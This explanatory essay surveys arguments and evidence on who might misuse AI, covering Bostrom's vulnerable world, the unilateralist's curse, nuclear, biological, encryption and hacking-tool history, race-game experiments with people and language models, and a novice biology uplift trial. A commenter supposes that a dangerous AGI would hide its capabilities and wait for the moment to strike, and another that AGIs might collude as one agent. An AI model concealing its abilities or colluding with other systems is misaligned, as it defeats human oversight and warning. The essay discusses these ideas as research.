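Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson object that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised terrorist groups. The model supports their objection, which *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes.

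### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction so easy that even a very small p was too high. His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that one could instead be made with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

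Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the excluded students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It also could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb.

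The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

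- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

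Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the home-made nuclear bombs.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use their power destructively, as when whoever strikes first can disarm the other side.
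- **Type 2b:** very many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, so that even well-coordinated people destroy themselves by accident.

For Type 1, the harm from each incident matters as much as the number of people who could cause one. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take a semi-skilled, five-person team a year to make. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one successful team would be enough to destroy it.

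Type 2a is close to the race account. Manhattan Project scientists briefly worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations ruled it out. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states a similar reason to strike first.

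### Bostrom's remedies and their costs

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world, one of which is to restrict technological development. He thinks halting it completely is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first.

Another option is to change people's motives. This could help with Type 2a, where a more peaceful attitude in a few governments would make a large difference, but it would do little for Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group willing to attack, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Devastating civilisation with a new weapon might take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands, and halving that group helps only if the number needed lies between its old size and its new one.

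That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" meant to stop nearly every attack in a Type 1 world. Everyone would wear a collar with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would review what it found. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. But it would not stop states from attacking one another, so Type 2a requires an institution strong enough to restrain them. Some Type 1 cases need such an institution too, because one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

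Bostrom concedes that these remedies could themselves be disastrous. Surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Constant monitoring could also radicalise people and so enlarge the group it was supposed to stop. The remedies for the two types can also conflict. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make wars between states more likely.

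Bostrom also argues against waiting for clear evidence of a vulnerability, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might allow only days to respond. One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but a future government could then switch it on for its own purposes. The case for accepting such drawbacks depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which he calls an open question.

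### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning actors can also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to do good and can each start a project alone. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person estimates that value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people and, by the same formula, about 97 percent with twenty.

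The person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. In 1859 many Australian landowners could have introduced wild rabbits. One of them, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The release of a dangerous AI model's weights could follow the same pattern. Nine developers might keep similar models closed, but the tenth could make their restraint pointless by publishing its weights.

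The curse can also work in reverse. If a group can act only when every member agrees, the most pessimistic member can block a good project. For example, a single major state could block a treaty to slow AI development if every major state had to ratify it.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, four people should each act only when their own estimate is above 1. Another is to let one person decide for the group. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss, though they recommend following laws and established institutions instead. Discussion can also help, unless the decision is whether to publish dangerous information.

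The calculation assumes that people make independent errors. Developers who rely on the same safety tests may all make the same mistake, which makes it less likely that one will err when the others don't. Existing institutions also provide some protection. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

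A more basic objection is that society has often benefited from people who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The case for conformity is therefore stronger for irreversible actions, where one mistake can outweigh many successes.

### Would a few builders decide the outcome first?

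Bergal's case requires a period in which many people can build unsafe AGI but nobody has yet done so. One commenter on Bergal's essay thought this unlikely because a couple of people would be able to build AGI before many could, and one of them probably would. In the commenter's view, things would then quickly get much better or much worse, before the others could build it.

The same commenter allowed for two exceptions. The world might already have a lot of spare hardware when someone discovers how to build AGI, so many people could build it as soon as the method leaked. Or a ban on AGI research might succeed for long enough that many people would have the means to build AGI before anyone did.

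Another commenter suggested that an actor able to build unsafe AGI might have only about a 1 percent chance of going ahead, because of laws or a widespread understanding of the danger. It would then take around 100 such actors, on average, before one did it. The first two actors would create a total risk of only 2 percent, compared with 75 percent if each had a 50 percent chance of going ahead. People who disagree over whether a few actors or many will decide the outcome therefore largely disagree about how likely each actor is to go ahead.

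Some replies gave reasons to think p is higher. One commenter expected few clear warnings, because an AGI capable of serious damage would also be clever enough to wait. Another had met two people who considered building AGI an important personal goal, one of whom had spoken of being ready to "walk over bodies" to do it. The commenter admitted that these two were probably not representative. But the first actors able to build AGI will not be a random sample either, since most will have spent heavily to build it.

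In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether the first AGI would matter so much. If progress is gradual, one system might cost $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker ones $100 million each, and a million even weaker ones $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, so the many weaker systems could together be more powerful than the best one. The commenter noted that this argument fails if running extra copies is cheap, because the best system would then be used everywhere.

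A million AI systems might not be a million independent actors. One commenter suspected that AGIs built by the same training method would cooperate as if they were a single agent. Others doubted this, partly because customers would not pay for a system that served other AIs instead of the customers.

### Cheaper computing power also helps the leader

Both sides of that exchange assume that followers eventually gain the abilities leaders already have. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leader may stay ahead as this happens. Better chips and algorithms let a developer get more performance from each dollar spent on training. As a result, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

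Suppose a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls tenfold each period. A leading company spends $100 million, a smaller company $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000. The smaller company can afford the ability after two periods and the hobbyist after four. By then, the leader's $100 million buys what $1 trillion would have bought at the start.

This example leaves out several things that affect the gap. Leading developers widen it by increasing their spending much faster than others and becoming more secretive about their methods, while published or stolen weights narrow it.

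The gap can also close because of a performance ceiling, a point beyond which further improvement has little use. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a much larger budget now gives almost no advantage. When the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect fades but the access effect continues, so followers catch up.

The hobbyist in the example has an ability as dangerous as the one the leader had four periods earlier. Staying ahead protects other people only if the leader's newer system can defend them against that ability.

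### When a stronger defender can offset many attackers

Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, where a leading developer could find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Even if both sides reached a performance ceiling, the richer side could run more copies of its model. Defence may be harder in biology, because even an excellent program for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. They cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), which found that greater investment by both sides can favour either attack or defence, depending on the weapon.

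The probability formula shows how good a defence must be. Suppose a thousand attackers would each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody opposed them, which makes at least one catastrophe almost certain. A defence that has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each attack still leaves a 39 percent risk of at least one catastrophe. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the defence must stop 99.9 percent of attacks, or 99.99 percent if there are ten thousand attackers.

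A shared defence can do much better. If all the attackers rely on the same software flaw, and a repair has a 95 percent chance of removing it everywhere, the remaining risk is about 5 percent. A defender with a large lead in capability therefore gains more where one solution protects everyone than where guards must stop each attacker separately.

A shared defence must also reach people in time. In Sotos's account of an engineered epidemic, defenders would have to detect the outbreak, identify the germ, develop and test a treatment, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease took hold. A better AI system might speed up the research more than the manufacturing or delivery. The attackers could also switch to a germ that needed a different treatment. In Sotos's example, if a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the world would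 remain exposed for a million years.

A defender doesn't need to stop every attack if each one does limited damage. Banks survive many thefts, but in Bostrom's example of a germ that can kill billions, even one successful attack would be too many. In Bergal's second scenario, where safe AGI comes first, the safe AGI would have to stop nearly every unsafe AGI if any of them could cause a catastrophe.

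The strongest developer must also want to defend other people. A model that finds software flaws can be used to attack software as well as repair it, and a state racing against a rival may prefer to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it.

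## The record of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, encryption and hacking tools

Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons, biological weapons, encryption and hacking tools. The history of these technologies offers evidence that models and arithmetic cannot. In each case, researchers can examine whether a few powerful actors or many small ones caused harm, or nearly did, and what restrained them.

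### Nuclear arsenals and near-accidents

The United States carried out the only two nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and the two countries built up their arsenals for decades. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads worldwide in 1986 and dates most of the reduction since then to the 1990s. Nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. All nine states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

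Mistaken fears helped to drive the nuclear build-up. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had four. Yusuf (2009) argues in *Predicting Proliferation* that such estimates gave American officials a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required, though the estimates also encouraged arms control. Intelligence agencies sometimes underestimated Soviet progress too. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, they still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

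Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve situations in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons, and thirteen that could have led to accidental or unauthorised use. He defines both groups broadly enough to include crises in which nuclear forces were only put on alert. But some cases came very close to nuclear use. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its commander, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Firing it also required the agreement of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, who persuaded Savitsky to surface instead.

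Machines also raised false alarms. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays of the American warning system. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in routine messages, so that first 2 and then 200 missiles appeared to be on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) record that commanders called off the response because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

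Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) examines 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world was lucky, because individuals often prevented disaster by breaking the rules. Brown's view fits the 1980 alarm, which commanders could check against separate sensors, better than it fits the submarine incident, where a great deal depended on one man's powers of persuasion.

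Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union had some cooperation on safety, since each was safer if the other's weapons were under control. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a weapon.

### Forecasts of many nuclear states

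Politicians and analysts expected nuclear weapons to spread to many more countries than they did. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints John F. Kennedy's warning, made before he became president, that up to 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes his later, better-known warning that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The table adds three forecasts from Yusuf's survey.

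| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Kennedy: 10, 15 or 20 nations with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | 5 had tested a weapon |
| February 1963 | Defence secretary Robert McNamara: at least 8 new nuclear powers possible within a decade | 2 emerged, China and Israel |
| March 1963 | Kennedy: possibly 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s | 6 to 8, depending on whether India and South Africa count |
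| 1966 | British analyst Leonard Beaton: as many as 32 by 1995 | 8 |
| 1975 | CIA: 10 more countries with the potential and incentives | 2 of them built weapons, Pakistan and South Africa |

A secret American intelligence estimate of June 1963 was more accurate. It predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, even though more countries would be able to build a bomb. The estimate, included in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), put the cost of a minimal programme producing two weapons a year at no more than $180 million, which many governments could have afforded.

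Most of the countries that could build a nuclear bomb chose not to, though most of the pessimists had counted them all as future nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risk, explains why in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The superpowers promised to protect allies that went without nuclear weapons. Export controls and inspections made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, and governments that persisted risked sanctions or air strikes. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without the bomb promise not to acquire it, now has 191 parties.

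The forecasts may also have helped to prevent what they predicted, so a good outcome does not show that they were foolish. In 1965, a committee advising President Johnson urged the United States to negotiate treaties, put pressure on individual countries and set an example, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*.

Efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons also created dangers. In the early 1960s, the United States studied options for attacking China's nuclear facilities, including with a nuclear weapon. In 1969, a Soviet official asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on the same facilities.

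### Why a scarce material made control possible

Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the form that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share to weapons grade takes specialised industrial equipment. Plutonium must be made in a reactor and then separated in a reprocessing plant. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a few kinds of facility, and exporters can refuse to sell parts for them.

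These controls did not stop every determined state. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite inspections, and a network led by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan gave nuclear assistance to several countries. Terrorists face a higher barrier. Bennett considers uranium enrichment far beyond their ability, so they would have to buy or steal enriched uranium, or get a weapon from a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, confirmed 16 cases between 1993 and 2012 in which people illegally held or traded highly enriched uranium or plutonium. However, Bennett knows of no case in which a terrorist group came close to acquiring a weapon.

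The nuclear record therefore contains many near-disasters caused by a few states and none caused by small actors, who have never had a bomb. This shows that governments have guarded nuclear material fairly well, but it provides almost no evidence about how many people would use a bomb if they could get one.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons depend less on scarce materials than nuclear weapons do, so they are a better test of what small groups can do. States still did most of the harm. The Japanese army killed many thousands of people in China through biological attacks and experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

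One side can keep racing after the other has stopped. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme, later said that until he visited the former American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans were doing the same.

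The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have tried to make biological weapons. It had thousands of members, great wealth and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. The sect did more harm with the nerve agent sarin, killing more than 20 people in attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

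In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one insider killed more people with a biological weapon than a rich sect had, because he had a specialist's experience and access to a state laboratory.

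These two cases suggest that a lack of skill and access restrained small actors more than a lack of money or malice did. If AI could replace the experience that Aum lacked, the history of failed attacks would be a poor guide to the future. But Aum is only one group, and its leaders' erratic decisions may have contributed to its failure.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition because officials feared it would help criminals and foreign governments communicate in secret. Companies could usually export only weakened versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to search. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke one in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the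 work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home were far too strong to break this way.

American export controls on encryption failed because encryption is mostly knowledge. Programmers abroad could write strong encryption software from published descriptions, and foreign companies could sell it. After the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, copies soon left the country. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export and readers abroad could scan into a computer.

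American companies complained that they were losing sales, and some judges ruled that computer code was protected speech. The government lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that encryption then became the basis for online banking and shopping. In 2015 researchers found that the old controls had also left a weakness. Attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using the weak export keys, which developers had never removed.

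Criminals use encryption, which frustrates the police, but no catastrophe followed its release. The case shows how hard it is to contain useful software that many people can write. It is weaker evidence about how much harm to expect from AI, because encryption mainly protects information and cannot itself attack anyone.

### Hacking tools

With hacking tools, rivalry between states directly helped other attackers. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote EternalBlue, an exploit that used the flaw to take over computers across a network. The agency kept the flaw secret for years to use it for spying. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a still-unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

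In May 2017 other attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

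The harm came from the spread of a hacking tool, EternalBlue, but its two most destructive users were probably states rather than small actors. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Criminals also used EternalBlue, in less destructive attacks. A patch had been available for two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it.

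Small actors have caused serious damage in other cases. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that, in the early years of the web, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded by rewarding people who reported flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster. Free programs that find flaws far faster than an unaided person became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. A software attack also leaves time to recover, which an attack with a deadly germ may not.

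### How much a few cases can support

A few cases can disprove a general claim. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make nuclear weapons had resisted doing so. Sweden, Canada and others soon proved that a country with that ability could choose not to use it. Cases can also show how something might go wrong, as the submarine incident did.

These cases are much less useful for estimating probabilities. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the past 80 years, the world would still have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding one. Even at 3.7 percent a year, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of avoiding one, yet at that same rate the chance of a war in the next 50 years would be about 85 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore consistent with both a low risk and an alarming one.

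Near misses add some information, but nobody knows how near they were. Only one of the three senior officers on Savitsky's submarine, Arkhipov, reportedly objected at first to using the torpedo. Bennett asks whether that means the odds of using it were one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Most of the known incidents are American because the United States has declassified the most documents, so the list gives only a minimum number of close calls and is a poor basis for comparing countries.

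### The nuclear analogy for AI

OpenAI's founders have suggested that superintelligence may need something like the IAEA. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study technology and security, argue against this approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has one dominant strategic use, the bomb. Controls on AI would therefore interfere with legitimate activity much more than nuclear controls do.

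Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can separate peaceful from military work because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. Inspectors could not separate the uses of an AI system that helps chemists design drugs in this way, because it has no separate mode for designing poisons.

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms achieve more with the same hardware.

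Others think chips are similar enough to uranium for the comparison to be useful. Klyman and Piliero call it fortunate that AI and nuclear weapons both need finite physical inputs, and estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Robichaud thinks computing power is probably AI's limiting factor, and that observers can locate the large clusters that train leading models.

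Separating training from copying resolves part of this disagreement. Chips limit who can train a frontier model, but Klyman and Piliero themselves think it is nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once it exists. Uranium, by contrast, limits the production of every bomb, including those built after the first. The comparison with uranium therefore supports controls on a race between a few developers better than it supports controls on small actors.

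The falling cost of AI further weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. McNamara feared the spread of nuclear weapons partly because he expected them to become two to five times cheaper. Pan and Cheng's *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the cost of language models by as much as 96 percent, or 25-fold. Better equipment has also made enrichment easier, but a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Pan and Cheng conclude that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough against non-state actors, who can run open models unmonitored.

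Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value that AI lacks. Even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while a slightly better AI system brings only a slightly larger advantage. If they are right, a state that comes second loses much less than people who fear a race tend to assume. They accept that superintelligence could be an exception, though they call the idea unproven. Their argument is also about AI's value to states, and a small improvement could matter enormously to a terrorist if it made the hardest step of an attack possible.

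Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear case, that weak rules can become stronger. He compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, and says a stronger system took three decades and shocks such as India's 1974 test to develop. Governments had that time because nuclear weapons material stayed difficult to make, but they may have less time with AI because its costs are falling.

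## Controlled experiments on racing and on help for novices

There are only a few historical cases of each danger, and they differ in many ways. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition and compare the results. They have studied races by having people and AI models play simple games for points, and proliferation by measuring how much AI helps novices with skills an attacker might need.

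### A race game with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies developing a new technology. Each participant had one rival. In every round, the two chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

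The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round than Safe ones, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

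Companies have a strong incentive to play Unsafe at every risk level. If both play Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once and the other never does, the first wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, playing Unsafe once brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the company can expect about 99 points. But if both companies play Unsafe in every round, they tie again and both face the maximum risk.

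| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The predictions come from a model in which higher-earning strategies gradually spread through a population. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model from the original study in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People's behaviour changed far less with the risk than the model predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that people have only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switch at random.

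The two researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and people's general willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing these results, and its members chose Unsafe more often. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk. At 10 percent, two companies that always play Unsafe have a slightly higher expected payoff than two that always play Safe, so there is little reason to be cautious. The groups also played at different times, and about 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices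 between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

### Reacting to a rival and falling behind

The study's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their opponent, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

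This is what the race account predicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The preregistered regression allows each pair of players its own general level of recklessness. With that allowance, the same comparison gives only about 1.3 times the odds, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

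The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the regression (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe.

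The experiment always had two players, so it cannot show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, as the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan usually predict. It also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it does not measure how much competition adds to risk-taking.

The experiment also leaves out Gan's hazard externality, the danger that a developer ignores because it falls on others. A setback took away the winner's earnings but not the loser's. If the players had shared the risk, they might have been more careful out of concern for each other, or they might have taken more risks because the other player would bear part of the loss.

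### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues repeated the game with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In two-player races, seven models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 percent, but they varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did.

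When the researchers' instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time.

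Even a steady rise would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also reduced the payoff for playing Safe and lengthened the instructions the models had to read. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two players, a third of a point with three and nothing with four, and it loses 0.2 points with five.

A model can also return a valid move without following the game. The researchers tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. When they replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with two letters, the story around the game changed the model's choices under one assignment of the letters but had no effect when the letters were swapped. Other models may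 have followed the game better, but only Qwen2.5-7B took the full test. Still, these results are a reason for caution in treating AI players as stand-ins for companies or governments.

Role-playing exercises, in which people act as governments and companies in an imagined crisis, can include things the race game leaves out, such as negotiation, secrecy and shifting alliances. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2025 article by Gruetzemacher and colleagues on simulation games of AI races. These exercises are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but poorly suited to measuring how often it would, because the players and the organisers' decisions change between sessions.

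### AI help in the laboratory

For small actors, the corresponding question is how much AI improves what an unskilled person can do. Researchers call this improvement uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human performance caused by access to AI, whether the task is harmful or beneficial. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out. The comparison group can usually search the internet, because a would-be attacker could do that anyway.

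*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

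The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or greatly increasing it.

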